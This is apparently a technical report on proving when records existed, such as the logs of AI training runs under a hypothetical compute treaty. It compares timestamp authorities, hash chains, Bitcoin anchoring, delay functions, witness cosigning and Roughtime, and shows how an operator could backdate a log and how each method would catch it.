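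These rules give a commercial provider good reasons to be honest and careful, but they would help less between rival states. The legal presumption doesn't bind the American or Chinese government, and a state that wanted one false token could promise to cover the provider's losses. An audit every two years could easily miss a single false token, much as WoSign's auditor missed several problems at that company. The presumption also covers only when the data existed, not when the chips began to train.

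### Expiry, broken algorithms and renewal

A token can become harder to verify over time, even if the authority is honest and its key is safe. RFC 9921 includes an example token from FreeTSA dated 29 August 2025, but the authority's certificate expired on 11 March 2026, a month after the RFC appeared. The signature is still mathematically valid, but after expiry the certificate's issuer may no longer report whether someone has stolen the key, and many programs will reject the token.

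Someone who breaks the signature scheme can also forge tokens for any past date without stealing a key. If the hash function is broken, an operator can prepare two logs with the same hash, have one stamped, and later present the other. Adams and colleagues used SHA-1 and MD5 as examples of hash functions in 2001, and researchers have since produced pairs of inputs with the same hash for both.

The remedy is renewal, which means timestamping an old token again before it fails. Suppose a token from December 2027 covers a log head, and by 2031 its signature scheme looks weak. The operator collects the log, the old token and the lists of revoked certificates, and gets a new token over all of them from an authority that uses a stronger scheme. If somebody breaks the old scheme in 2035, a verifier can still rely on the December 2027 date, because the new token proves that the old one existed in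 2031, when nobody could have forged it. If the operator had waited until 2036 to renew, the new token would not support that date, since the old token could have been forged after the scheme was broken.

Renewal takes little work for a log that chains its tokens into later entries, because one new token over the latest log head covers every earlier entry and token as long as the hash function is sound. If the hash function is weak, the operator must hash the full log again with a stronger one. A verifier that holds only old log heads cannot do this alone, because it does not have the log entries.

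Knowing when to renew a timestamp is the hard part. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that American agencies had already warned on 2 December of recent discoveries, which they said did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

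This shows that a few people can know of a weakness before the public does, though it is not evidence that anyone can forge a timestamp. Renewal works only if it happens before anyone can forge a token, and outsiders may never learn when that became possible. The companies told the US government first, so in a treaty between the United States and China, one side could know that a type of token had become doubtful while the other still relied on it.

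Operators and authorities can prepare without knowing which algorithms are affected. The joint statement recommends moving quickly to the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Both companies have moved up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. A treaty that starts in 2028 could require tokens that use the new standards from its first day, and operators could renew their older tokens now.

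A newer signature scheme may still be unsafe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, although no production system was affected. Getting two tokens for each log head, under signature schemes that rest on unrelated mathematics, would be safer because a forger would have to break both schemes.

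## How can a record be dated without trusting one authority?

An RFC 3161 token depends on one secret key, and whoever holds that key can put any date on a record. In their 1991 paper, Haber and Stornetta tried to make false dates infeasible even when the timestamping service helps the forger. Their solution ties each stamp to stamps that other people already hold.

### Linked timestamps

The service numbers the requests it receives and answers request *n* with a signed certificate:

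$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ \mathrm{id}_n,\ y_n,\ L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\ \mathrm{id}_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1}))$$

Here $t_n$ is the time, $\mathrm{id}_n$ identifies the client, $y_n$ is the hash the client submitted, and $L_n$ is the link to the previous certificate. The links form a hash chain, so each certificate commits to all the earlier ones. The client checks that the stated time is right. Once the next request arrives, the service tells the client who sent it.

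If the service tried on 9 January to issue the invented laboratory a stamp dated 20 December, it would have to insert the stamp into the existing sequence, say between certificates 5,000 and 5,001. But another client has held certificate 5,001 since December, and that certificate's link contains the hash from request 5,000, not the laboratory's. To fit the new stamp in, the service would have to find two inputs with the same hash. It can't forward-date a stamp either, because a stamp for next Friday would have to contain hashes that other clients have not yet submitted.

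A verifier who suspects collusion can ask the next client for its certificate, then the client after that, and so on for as long as it likes. Haber and Stornetta found only one way to defeat this check, which is for the service to invent a chain of later certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would follow.

The method needs some clients to keep their certificates and the service to get frequent requests. A stamp's position shows only that it came between its neighbours, so the date is vague if the service gets only one request a day. But the ordering does not depend on signatures. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December turn out to affect a signature scheme, a linked chain would keep its order as long as its hash function is sound.

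### Printing the hash in a newspaper

A service can rule out an invented chain of hashes by publishing its latest hash where nobody can alter it. A verifier then follows the chain only from the record to the next published hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep copies. They also arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree to shorten the check.

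Haber and Stornetta founded a company, Surety, based on the idea. It combines each week's hashes into one value, which it prints as an advertisement in the Sunday edition of *The New York Times*. According to BSV Blockchain's *The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*, Surety was still doing this 30 years after the first advertisement. A customer needs only the printed value and its own stamp to check a record, so the proof can outlast the company. Surety's *Our Technology* adds that nobody, including Surety, can backdate a stamp. This is true for any week whose value is already in print, but within the current week customers depend on Surety's clock and on each other's certificates.

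The invented treaty's deadline, 1 January 2028, falls on a Saturday, so the nearest Sunday editions are those of 26 December and 2 January. If a laboratory waits until 9 January to insert a start entry for 20 December, it cannot make that entry match the value printed on 26 December. But if the 2 January value is the first to cover an entry, the newspaper cannot show whether the entry existed before midnight on Friday. A treaty that relied on print would need an edition published on the day of the deadline.

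Rival services can also record their log heads in each other's logs instead of in a newspaper. *Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement*, by Maniatis and Baker, describes services that distrust one another but regularly exchange log heads. Each service checks that an incoming head extends the last one it received, then adds it to its own log. A service would need the others to rewrite their pasts in order to rewrite its own. Each participant can judge dates against its own log, though less precisely. The prototype supported several hundred services and used 2–8% of a PC's processing capacity.

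### Random beacons and dating from both sides

A published hash gives only a not-after bound. For a not-before bound, as Bayer and colleagues note, the record must contain something nobody could have predicted. A random beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable values at set times, can supply it. The US standards agency NIST runs one. Suppose a beacon publishes a value at 12:00:00, the operator puts it into a record, and the operator publishes a log head covering the record at 12:10:00. If the operator finished the record at time $w$, then

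$$12{:}00{:}00 \;\le\; w \;\le\; 12{:}10{:}00.$$

This method does not use the operator's own clock. The time bounds apply only to the finished record, however, and most of its text could have been written earlier that day.

Suppose the laboratory writes a start entry on 9 January and dates it 20 December. Including the beacon value from 9 January would reveal the backdating, so the laboratory leaves that value out. If the rules require a value, the laboratory can copy the one from 20 December, because beacons keep their old values public.

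The rules therefore have to establish both the earliest and the latest time a log head could have been made. They could require every log head to contain a recent beacon value and to reach an outsider within ten minutes of that value's release. If an entry dated 20 December first appears on 9 January, its log head contains either a January value, which contradicts the entry's date, or a December value, which shows that it arrived 20 days late.

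In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) tested a system with this kind of rule, though they built it to limit how many fake identities one party can keep active online. Participants had to compute a proof from a fresh beacon value and get it into a log before a shared deadline. The verifier accepted all 320 honest proofs and rejected all 25 attacks, which included late submissions and proofs prepared from a guessed beacon value. The attacks were five attempts at each of five known types, so the results mainly show that the checks work as designed. The system also assumes that the log does not backdate its receipts. Maleki and colleagues propose reducing that risk by requiring receipts from several independent logs.

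A dishonest beacon operator who learns next week's value today can write a record now that appears to date from next week. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) suggests having outside witnesses add their own randomness, so that even someone who has compromised the beacon cannot predict its output.

Todd has proposed a server that supplies both bounds. It receives a hash, returns a nonce that it has kept secret until then, and signs a statement of when it did each. If the signed time is $T$ with uncertainty $\epsilon$, the hash arrived $s$ seconds before $T$, and the nonce left $p$ seconds after $T$, then the hashed record existed by $T - s + \epsilon$. Anything that contains the nonce dates from after $T + p - \epsilon$. The bounds could be very precise, but one dishonest server could falsify both.

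### Bitcoin's blocks and their loose clock

OpenTimestamps uses a public blockchain in place of the newspaper. Its servers collect hashes from many users, combine them in a Merkle tree and put the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Miners, who compete to add blocks to the chain, then include the transaction in a block. Todd, who developed the system, explains that users pay nothing because one transaction can cover an unlimited number of timestamps. The user keeps the path from the record's hash to the block. According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, this proves that the data "existed prior to some point in time".

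The order of blocks is very hard to change because each block's header includes a hash of the previous header. On 9 January, a forger who wanted to insert a hash into a block from 20 December would have to redo that block and roughly 2,900 later ones, then overtake the other miners while they kept working.

The time in a header is much less reliable, because the miner writes it. *Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (Szalachowski, 2018) describes the two rules that limit it. A block's time must be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks, and less than two hours ahead of the network's time, which each computer estimates from the clocks of the computers it connects to. With a block about every ten minutes, the median of the last eleven is normally about an hour old. A single miner can therefore date a block about an hour early or two hours late, and a majority of miners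 acting together could hold the median back much longer.

Only an early header time can make a not-after bound false. A late one makes the bound looser but still true, whereas an early one could put a record made at 00:30 on 1 January into a block dated 23:40 on 31 December. In *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016), the developer of OpenTimestamps asked other Bitcoin developers to review a scheme for interpreting these times. A treaty could simply add a margin of several hours to the header time. A verifier could also run its own Bitcoin software and note when each block arrives. The *Bitcoin Block Arrival Time Dataset* (bitcoin-data) contains arrival times that its contributors recorded this way.

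Szalachowski's own proposal places each block between two tokens from a timestamp authority:

1. When block $i-1$ appears, the verifier combines its header with a secret random number, hashes the result and gets a token for it at time $T_0$.
2. The verifier puts a hash of that token into a transaction, which miners include in block $i$.
3. The verifier gets a second token, at time $T_1$, for the header of block $i$.

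Block $i$ contains something that did not exist before $T_0$, and the block existed by $T_1$. The two times are normally about ten minutes apart. The secret number prevents a hostile miner from recognising the transaction and leaving it out.

This brings back the authority that Bitcoin was supposed to replace, and Szalachowski does not consider malicious authorities, except to note that one would contradict itself if it signed a $T_0$ later than $T_1$. The combination still has an advantage over a token alone, because someone who steals the authority's key in 2029 can forge a token for December 2027 but cannot place it in that month's blocks.

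Developers are now applying this kind of anchoring to other logs, including those of AI agents. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, applies it to the logs of transparency services, which keep public records of signed statements. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors AI agents' logs on a blockchain. It protects the events that reach the recorder but explicitly does not aim to show that every event did. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* also accepts other anchors, including timestamp authorities and public logs, if the designers state whom users must trust. Its own design puts the anchor outside the control of whoever runs the agents.

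### Delay functions, which prove age

An operator can produce some evidence of age without any outside party. A verifiable delay function (VDF) is a calculation whose steps have to run one after another, so adding more chips does not speed it up, although anyone can check the result quickly. A common version squares a number $s$ times in a mathematical group whose size nobody knows:

$$y = x^{2^s}$$

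Maleki and colleagues measured about 140,000 squarings a second on a laptop and found that checking a result took 15 to 33 milliseconds, however long the calculation had taken.

Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner build timestamps from a verifiable delay function (VDF) in *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions*. The operator keeps a VDF running on the hash of its latest log block. When a new record arrives, the operator stops the calculation, puts the output and the record into a new block, and starts again from there. The amount of calculation done since a record was added indicates its minimum age. To get a calendar date, the verifier subtracts that age from the date it receives the proof. The method does not stop an operator from making a record look younger than it is.

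Its weak point is the forger's speed. If a forger computes $\alpha$ times as fast as the scheme assumes, it can make a record look up to $\alpha$ times its true age. Landerreche and colleagues also limit forgery by the time since the attacker took over the machine, but that is no help here, because the operator has controlled its machines from the start. Suppose it writes an entry today and wants to backdate it by $g$ days. After a wait of $d$ days the entry must look $d + g$ days old, so

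$$d + g \le \alpha d, \quad\text{which gives}\quad d \ge \frac{g}{\alpha - 1}.$$

For the laboratory's 20 days, a forger who is 10% faster needs 200 days, one who is twice as fast needs 20, and one who is eight times as fast needs just under three.

Landerreche and colleagues assume a speed advantage of at most a factor of two. According to Maleki and colleagues, that is roughly the advantage of the fastest known ordinary processor over a median PC. The same processor is about eight times as fast as a small cloud server, and a hypothetical specialised chip would be about 28 times as fast as that server, which would cut the laboratory's wait to 18 hours. The chip's speed is extrapolated from a published design and is not an upper limit. A treaty could require operators to use the fastest ordinary processors, but the hypothetical chip would still be 3.6 times as fast, and the laboratory would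 have to wait only about eight days. A state could well build such a chip in secret, and the method also assumes that nobody has found a mathematical shortcut. VDFs are therefore better as a supplement than as the main evidence in a case close to a deadline.

### Witnesses who sign the time

The remaining approach is to have several outsiders sign the log head together with the time they saw it. Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper described a version in which the record's hash selects $k$ witnesses at random from all users of the system. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of users is corrupt, a forger needs about $\epsilon^{-k}$ attempts to find a hash that selects only accomplices. With half the users corrupt and 20 witnesses, that is about a million attempts, which takes seconds if the operator can vary some unimportant detail of the record. The scheme therefore needs many witnesses and a large population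 of users, which a treaty may not have.

In a system by Syta and colleagues, a fixed group of witnesses checks an authority's statements before cosigning them. A witness refuses to sign if the stated time is minutes or hours off. Someone who steals the authority's key therefore cannot secretly backdate a stamp by more than the witnesses tolerate without also corrupting enough of them. In tests, more than 8,000 witnesses cosigned a statement in under two seconds.

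Sigsum, a project that develops public logs of signatures, put a time in its cosignatures for a different reason. Its logs rely on monitors, who download the entries to look for suspicious ones. Sigsum (2021) described an attacker who controls a monitor's connections. The witnesses have signed log heads *a* to *f*, but the attacker passes on only *a*, *b* and *c*, whose signatures are all valid. The attacker then adds a malicious entry under head *g*. Other users accept it, while the monitor may not see it for weeks, even though neither the log nor the witnesses have done anything wrong. If each head includes a time that the witnesses have roughly checked, the monitor can reject heads that are too old.

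In a follow-up discussion recorded by Sigsum (2021), one participant objected that monitors should instead collect heads from several places. Another replied that this was a heavy burden and that accepting a time nobody has checked means trusting the log. They agreed that checking a log's freshness and checking its consistency are separate jobs, which different witnesses could do.

Sigsum later put the time into the cosignature itself. On the project's mailing list, Möller interprets a cosignature as three claims by the witness: it has seen this version of the log, it had seen no newer version by the stated time, and this version includes every entry it has ever cosigned for that log.

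A treaty's verifier would be in the monitor's position, since an operator could keep showing it the head from 30 December while the log grew. If the verifier insists on cosignatures less than an hour old, it will notice the stale head within the hour. An RFC 3161 timestamp authority will stamp two incompatible logs without knowing it, but an honest witness will not cosign a version that drops entries it signed before. The operator must still register a single log, because otherwise it could have a second one cosigned under another name.

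A witness can still lie about the time. Sigsum compares this with a contract dated 20 August that one party forgets to sign until two weeks later. Once that party has signed, nobody can prove that the signature was late. This is a reason to require several witnesses, as with timestamp authorities, although it is harder to determine which ones rival states would accept. Requiring more signatures also makes obstruction easier. If a treaty requires five signatures out of seven, any three witnesses can block an honest operator by refusing to sign.

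| Method | Bound on the record | Typical precision | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked timestamps | Not-after; the stamping itself has both bounds | Gap between neighbouring requests | The service, with enough real or invented clients to satisfy the verifier |
| Hash in a newspaper | Not-after | One week for Surety | Practically nobody once libraries hold copies |
| Random beacon value | Not-before | Seconds or minutes, depending on how often the beacon publishes | The beacon's operator, by revealing values early |
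| Hash in Bitcoin | Not-after | A few hours | One miner by about an hour; a majority of miners by more |
| Bitcoin block between two tokens | Not-after; the block itself has both bounds | About ten minutes | The timestamp authority, with a miner's help |
| Verifiable delay function | Not-after, from a minimum age | Worsens with the record's age and the forger's speed | The operator alone, with faster hardware or a mathematical shortcut |
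| Timestamped cosignatures | Not-after | Seconds to minutes | The operator and the required number of witnesses |

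## How does Roughtime expose a time server that lies?

If one witness signs a log head late and dates it early, nobody can prove it. Adam Langley and Matt Braithwaite designed Roughtime, a protocol for fetching the time over the internet, so that a client can catch some false times and prove to others that they are false. They intended it for ordinary computers. In the announcement, ImperialViolet's *Roughtime* (2016), Langley estimated that wrong clocks on users' computers caused at least 25% of certificate errors in the Chrome browser. He also objected that existing protocols expect each client to trust one or more time servers absolutely.

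Authentication doesn't remove that need for trust. Meta's public time service now supports Network Time Security (NTS), which lets a device check that the time came from Meta and that nobody changed it on the way (Obleukhov, 2026, *NTS*). If Meta's server sent a false time, the check would still succeed.

*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) sets out draft 19, the current version of the protocol. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, accepted it in March for publication as an Experimental RFC (IESG, *Document Action*, 2026). An Experimental RFC is a specification for people to try out, not an internet standard. In July the draft was still with the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication, according to minutes of an IETF meeting (2026). There was no sign of a published RFC by early December.

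### One request and its answer

A single exchange works like this:

1. The client generates a random 32-byte nonce and sends it to the server, normally with a hash of the public key it expects the server to use.
2. The server collects the requests that arrive at about the same time, hashes each one and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes.
3. The server signs one short message for the whole batch. The message contains the root of the tree, the time at which the server processed the requests (the midpoint, MIDP) and a margin of error in seconds (the radius, RADI).
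4. Each client receives the signed message, its position in the tree and the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root.
5. The client hashes its own request, follows the path and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, the server must have signed after the request arrived, because it could not have guessed the nonce.

Batching lets a server answer many more requests while sending each client little extra data. With 64 requests in a tree, each client needs six neighbouring hashes, or 192 bytes. int08h's *Scalable, Lie-Detecting Timeserving with Roughtime*, which describes an older version of the protocol, calculates that one processor core could sign answers to 3.9 million requests a second with batches of that size, compared with about 61,000 if it signed each answer separately.

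By signing, the server guarantees that the true time lay between MIDP − RADI and MIDP + RADI when it processed the request. A valid signature proves only that the server gave this guarantee. The radius, RADI, must be at least one second. Servers without information on leap seconds, the extra seconds occasionally added to keep UTC in step with the Earth's rotation, should use at least three.

Ladd and Dansarie set no maximum radius, and the field can hold a value of up to 136 years. A server that always stated a radius of 30 days could backdate an answer by 20 days without breaking its guarantee. A treaty would therefore have to limit the radius, perhaps to ten seconds.

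The server signs its answers with a temporary key so its long-term key can stay off machines connected to the internet. A certificate signed with the long-term key contains the temporary key and the earliest and latest times that key may sign for, called MINT and MAXT. The client rejects any answer whose midpoint falls outside that window.

Servers should also send a few deliberately broken answers, such as a wrong time with an invalid signature, to make sure clients check signatures. They must never put a valid signature on a wrong time, so a server caught doing so cannot claim it was only a test.

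### Proving which answer came first

Suppose an operator holds two ordinary timestamp tokens for the same record from different authorities, one dated 20 December and the other 9 January. The tokens don't contradict each other, because the operator may have requested one in December and the other in January. To prove that one of them is false, someone would have to show that the token dated 9 January was signed before the one dated 20 December.

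Roughtime provides this proof by making each request depend on the previous answer. The client queries at least three servers, run by different parties, one after another. Only its first nonce is purely random. Every later one is

$$n_{k+1} = H(\mathrm{resp}_k \parallel \mathrm{rand}_k)$$

where $\mathrm{resp}_k$ is the whole of answer *k*, $\mathrm{rand}_k$ is a new random value and $H$ is the first 32 bytes of the SHA-512 hash. The client could not compute this nonce before it had answer *k*, and the next server could not sign it before it arrived. The random value keeps the nonces unpredictable. The client stores it so that others can repeat the calculation later.

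This order leads to a simple test. Let $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ be the true times at which two servers processed their requests, with answer *i* coming before request *j*. If both servers kept their guarantees, then

$$\mathrm{MIDP}_i - \mathrm{RADI}_i \;<\; \tau_i \;<\; \tau_j \;<\; \mathrm{MIDP}_j + \mathrm{RADI}_j.$$

The client doesn't know the true times, but it can compare the two ends. For every pair of answers, it checks that

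$$\mathrm{MIDP}_i - \mathrm{RADI}_i \;\le\; \mathrm{MIDP}_j + \mathrm{RADI}_j.$$

If the check fails, no true times could satisfy both guarantees, so at least one server signed a wrong time.

In this example, three servers, A, B and C, each have a radius of three seconds. It is noon on 9 January. A and C are honest, but B dates everything 20 days early, to 20 December. The client sends one request a second.

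| Order of requests | Pair | Earlier answer: MIDP − RADI | Later answer: MIDP + RADI | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, then B | 9 January, 11:59:57 | 20 December, 12:00:04 | Fails |
| B, A, C | B, then A | 20 December, 11:59:57 | 9 January, 12:00:04 | Passes |
| B, A, C | B, then C | 20 December, 11:59:57 | 9 January, 12:00:05 | Passes |
| B, A, C | A, then C | 9 January, 11:59:58 | 9 January, 12:00:05 | Passes |
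| B, A, C, then B again | A, then B's second answer | 9 January, 11:59:58 | 20 December, 12:00:06 | Fails |

When A answers first, B's false date shows at once, because an answer dated January cannot come before one dated December. When B answers first, the dates pass the check, because the client could have received B's answer in December and waited 20 days before asking A. The false date then shows only when the client asks B again, so Ladd and Dansarie require the client to go through the servers a second time in the same order. A server that gives a future date fails the check against any honest server that answers after it.

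### Lies too small to catch

Small errors pass the test. Suppose A's clock is exact, both servers use a radius $R$, and B answers after A with a midpoint that is $\delta$ seconds too early. If the true times of the answers are $t_A$ and $t_B$, the check passes whenever

$$t_A - R \;\le\; t_B - \delta + R, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \;\le\; 2R + (t_B - t_A).$$

B can therefore be wrong by about two radii, or seven seconds if the radius is three seconds and the answers are one second apart. If A's own clock is slow by almost its full radius, B can be wrong by up to three seconds more.

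Ten seconds is no help to the invented laboratory, which needs 20 days, or 1,728,000 seconds.

The last term in the formula matters more, because it grows with the time between the two answers. Honest clients limit it by rejecting answers that take too long, but an outsider who later reads the chain cannot tell how long the client waited. According to the IETF's early draft *Roughtime* (2021), a client can roughly detect that somebody has delayed an answer but cannot prove it to a third party.

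### What a malfeasance report proves

When a check fails, the client should put the whole chain into a malfeasance report and send it to an address in its server list. For each answer, the report contains the request, the answer, the server's public key and the random value that went into the nonce. Nothing in the report is secret, and anyone can recompute the nonces, verify the signatures and repeat the failed comparison without trusting the client. A client cannot produce such a report if every server has kept its guarantee, because the report would need a valid signature on a wrong time.

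The report proves that at least one server was wrong, but not which one. The sample report in Draft 19 happens to illustrate this. The first server's answer decodes to 18:26:11 UTC on 16 March 2026, while the second and third both decode to exactly the same time on 15 March, all with a radius of three seconds. Ladd and Dansarie describe the third server as inconsistent with the other two, although it agrees with the second.

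That is probably a slip in the text. But the numbers alone don't show which server was wrong either, since the first could have been a day fast or the other two a day slow. A majority vote would go against the first. int08h likewise expects a server that is far off the others to be obvious, assuming the servers are not colluding.

Ladd and Dansarie define the format of the report but no procedure for judging it or for removing a server from the list, though they call such procedures essential for security. One simple option they mention is an online forum where a "court of human observers" would examine each case. That might be enough for a browser maker choosing among volunteer servers, but a government accused of running a false clock would be unlikely to accept the forum's judgment.

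### Using a chain to date a log

Roughtime's designers wanted to set clocks, but the protocol can also date records. The day after Roughtime was announced, Todd (2016) told the designers in *OpenTimestamps* that a Roughtime answer is in effect a trusted timestamp on a hash. Langley replied that they had noticed this and had no plans to use it.

The operator only has to replace the first random nonce with a hash of its log head. The first server then signs that hash together with the time, and every later server signs a nonce that depends on the hash. Notary, an open-source tool from 2018, does this for any file and keeps the chain as proof that the file existed.

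Each honest server in the chain gives a not-after bound. If at least one of them is honest, the log head existed no later than

$$\max_k \,(\mathrm{MIDP}_k + \mathrm{RADI}_k).$$

A verifier who isn't sure which servers are honest should therefore use the latest time in the chain. This is Todd's rule for choosing among several timestamp authorities, but Roughtime adds some protection for an honest operator. If a hostile server dates a December log head to the following January, an honest server that answers next will contradict it, and the operator can prove that something is wrong.

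The log head must go into the first nonce. Otherwise the laboratory could get a genuine answer from A on 20 December and keep it. On 9 January it could make the next nonce using a hash of its new log head in place of the random value, and have a corrupt server B sign it with a time one second after A's. The chain would pass the test even though A signed before the log head entered the chain.

An operator can also copy the last answer of a chain into its next log entry. Nobody could have predicted that answer's signature, so including it shows that the entry was written after the answer was signed, much as a beacon value shows that an entry was written after the value was published.

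A chain of six answers, with the requests and random values needed to check it, takes up about 9 kilobytes, judging by the sizes in the sample report. A year of hourly chains would take up less than 80 megabytes.

### When the client is the suspect

Roughtime relies on clients to audit the servers, which makes sense when the clients want the right time. Under a treaty, the client would be the operator, who may want a false answer. An operator would report a server that dated its logs too late, but keep quiet about one that backdated a January log to December.

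A dishonest operator can also query only the server that helps it, or discard every chain that fails and show the verifier one that passes. It can also arrange for B to give a false date only once. Suppose the operator queries the servers in the order B, A, C, B, A, C, and B's first answer says 20 December while its second correctly says 9 January. All 15 comparisons between the six answers pass, so even the second round doesn't expose B. The operator can then point to B's first signature and claim to have paused for 20 days before continuing.

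**Compulsory server lists** deal with much of this. The treaty would name the servers and require each log head to come with a chain that includes all of them, starts from that log head and spans no more than, say, one minute. On 9 January, the laboratory could not build such a chain dated 20 December, because A and C would answer with the correct date, and leaving them out would make the chain incomplete. The verifier could run the comparisons itself, so it would not need a malfeasance report from the laboratory.

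The problem then becomes missing answers. Roughtime has no error messages, so a server that ignores a request looks the same as a broken connection. If a dishonest operator is allowed to leave out some servers, it will leave out the honest ones, so a treaty would have to require answers from most of the named servers, for example four out of five.

Today's public servers would be a weak basis for such a list, so the treaty parties would probably have to set up their own. Someone asked the *proto-roughtime* mailing list for an up-to-date list of servers, and the reply, in January 2026, was that one of them was "still alive". Tanner Ryan updated another to draft 19 of the protocol in April. At the IETF's July meeting, testers reported that servers and clients built for different drafts still had trouble working together.

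If **opposing parties run the servers**, they are less likely to all help the same operator. If every chain must contain an American and a Chinese server, an American laboratory that wants a false December date needs help from whoever runs the Chinese server, who has every reason to refuse. This seems the most useful of the remedies, because it relies on a rival who benefits from exposing the lie instead of on an honest client.

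But a rival also has a reason to make an honest server look guilty. Suppose the American server answers 31 December and the Chinese server, asked just before it, answers 9 January. The chain proves that at least one is wrong, but each government can blame the other. A third server could break the tie, though two allied servers could also frame the honest one by giving the same false time. The protocol cannot settle such a dispute without outside evidence, such as the times the same servers gave other clients in that minute.

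**Independent probing** would supply some of this evidence. The verifier could query every server at random times and compare the answers with its own clock. If these queries came from varying network addresses, it would be hard for a server to answer them differently from other clients' queries, because nonces look random and requests don't identify the sender. Probing would soon reveal a server whose clock is wrong for everybody.

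Querying the server would not reveal one false answer given to a colluding operator, however many correct answers the verifier received. The operator can tell the server in advance which nonce to expect, and the server can answer only that request falsely.

Backdating would be harder if the server had to publish every root as it signed it. A root signed on 9 January but dated 20 December would then be missing from December's list. One 32-byte root a second adds up to only about a gigabyte a year. Roughtime doesn't require servers to publish their roots, though, and somebody would have to keep copies of the list so that the server could not rewrite it.

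A more direct remedy is to give the client's role to the verifier instead of the operator. The operator sends each log head to the verifier, which runs the chain. The verifier has no reason to hide a server's false date in the operator's favour, and it keeps the evidence. It already knows from its own clock when the log head arrived, but it needs the chain to convince others, including a government that suspects the verifier of inventing the date.

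### Stolen keys and servers that all agree

A thief who copies a server's temporary key can sign any timestamp between MINT and MAXT, even after that window has closed. The keys in the sample report cover about 37 days, from 9 March to 15 April. If B's key had a window of similar length that included 20 December, a thief who stole it on 9 January could still sign the December date the laboratory wants.

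Using a new temporary key every day would reduce the risk if the server deleted each old one, as in Todd's design for timestamp authorities. Ladd and Dansarie set no maximum window, so a treaty would have to. Shorter windows don't help if someone steals or misuses the long-term key, which can certify a new temporary key for any past day. Servers could guard against this by publishing each temporary public key before its window opens, so that any key not published in time would be suspect. Ladd and Dansarie propose querying several servers. A thief would then need a key from every server whose answer the treaty requires.

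If all the servers in a chain collude, or one thief has all their keys, Roughtime gives no protection, because its test compares the servers' answers only with each other, not with the true time. On 9 January, the colluding servers or the thief could sign six consistent answers dated 20 December. Only evidence from outside the chain could expose the false date, such as a verifier's record showing that it did not receive the log head in December when it should have.

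A break in the signature scheme would have the same effect without any collusion. Every Roughtime server signs with Ed25519, a common scheme that a large quantum computer could break. Anyone who could forge Ed25519 signatures could forge answers from every server, including those of rival states, so adding more servers would not help. Ladd and Dansarie acknowledge that this version will not be secure against quantum computers and that somebody will have to design a new one before they arrive. They allow only one scheme per version to avoid incompatible or badly configured servers.

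The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December make this more urgent, although they may not affect Ed25519. Other parts of the internet are already deploying post-quantum authentication. The IETF's *Post-Quantum Authentication* (2026) describes a two-day workshop in Prague in October where people doing this work met.

Like other timestamps, old Roughtime chains can still serve as evidence after Ed25519 is broken if someone timestamps them again before that happens. In 2016, Todd suggested that OpenTimestamps should timestamp Roughtime responses in Bitcoin, so that people could still verify them after the servers' keys had expired or been revoked.

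## How can an operator falsify the clocks in its own data centre?

The invented laboratory will have many dates to change if it waits until its run is over to falsify the logs. It can avoid much of that work by setting its clocks back by 20 days before the run begins. The job scheduler and the training software then record the false dates in the right order and with plausible gaps, so nobody has to edit a log. This works best on newly installed machines, which have no genuine records from those 20 days to conflict with the false ones.

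### How a server knows the time

A server builds its time up in layers, which Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, examine one by one:

1. A quartz crystal produces a signal at a nearly constant rate.
2. A counter in the processor counts the cycles of that signal from the moment the machine starts. It holds a number, not a date.
3. The operating system converts the count into seconds and adds them to a known starting time. Programs read the result as the date and time.
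4. Crystals run slightly fast or slow as the temperature changes, so the system regularly compares its clock with a time server or with GPS satellites and corrects it.

When a machine runs several virtual machines (simulated computers that share its hardware), a program called the hypervisor can give each one its own version of the counter.

Nasrullah and Anwar distinguish three kinds of manipulation. A clock can jump to another time, run too fast or too slow, or become less precise, so that a clock meant to be right to the millisecond is right only to the second. The owner can cause all three at every layer:

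| Layer | Jump | Wrong speed | Lost precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal and counter | Shifting the counter's value | Heating the crystal with a laser | Causing errors while the system calculates the time |
| Operating system or hypervisor | Setting the clock | Slowing the counter that a virtual machine sees | Holding up the regular clock updates |
| Network or satellite | Replaying old time messages | Delaying messages by a growing amount | Replaying satellite signals late |

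An operator can set its clocks to any date because it has administrator rights, which give it access to the same function that time-correction software uses to set the clock. It therefore doesn't need methods such as lasers, which are for attackers without that access. Most attackers in the survey first have to break in, often through a software flaw that gives them administrator rights.

For the laboratory's 20 days, a jump is the obvious choice. Lost precision would gain it only seconds.

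Each manipulation can leave traces. After a backward jump, new log entries carry earlier times than the ones before them. A slow clock falls further and further behind other clocks, and a blocked time server stops responding without explanation. But if the operator shifts every clock in the building by the same amount, comparing them won't reveal the change. The shift would show if the operator mistakenly let in outside data, such as a timestamp token from January in a log dated 20 December.

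### Signed answers that arrive late

A client can authenticate a time server's answer and then ignore it. An operator can fetch the correct time every minute, keep the signed replies as proof of good conduct, and still run its clocks 20 days behind.

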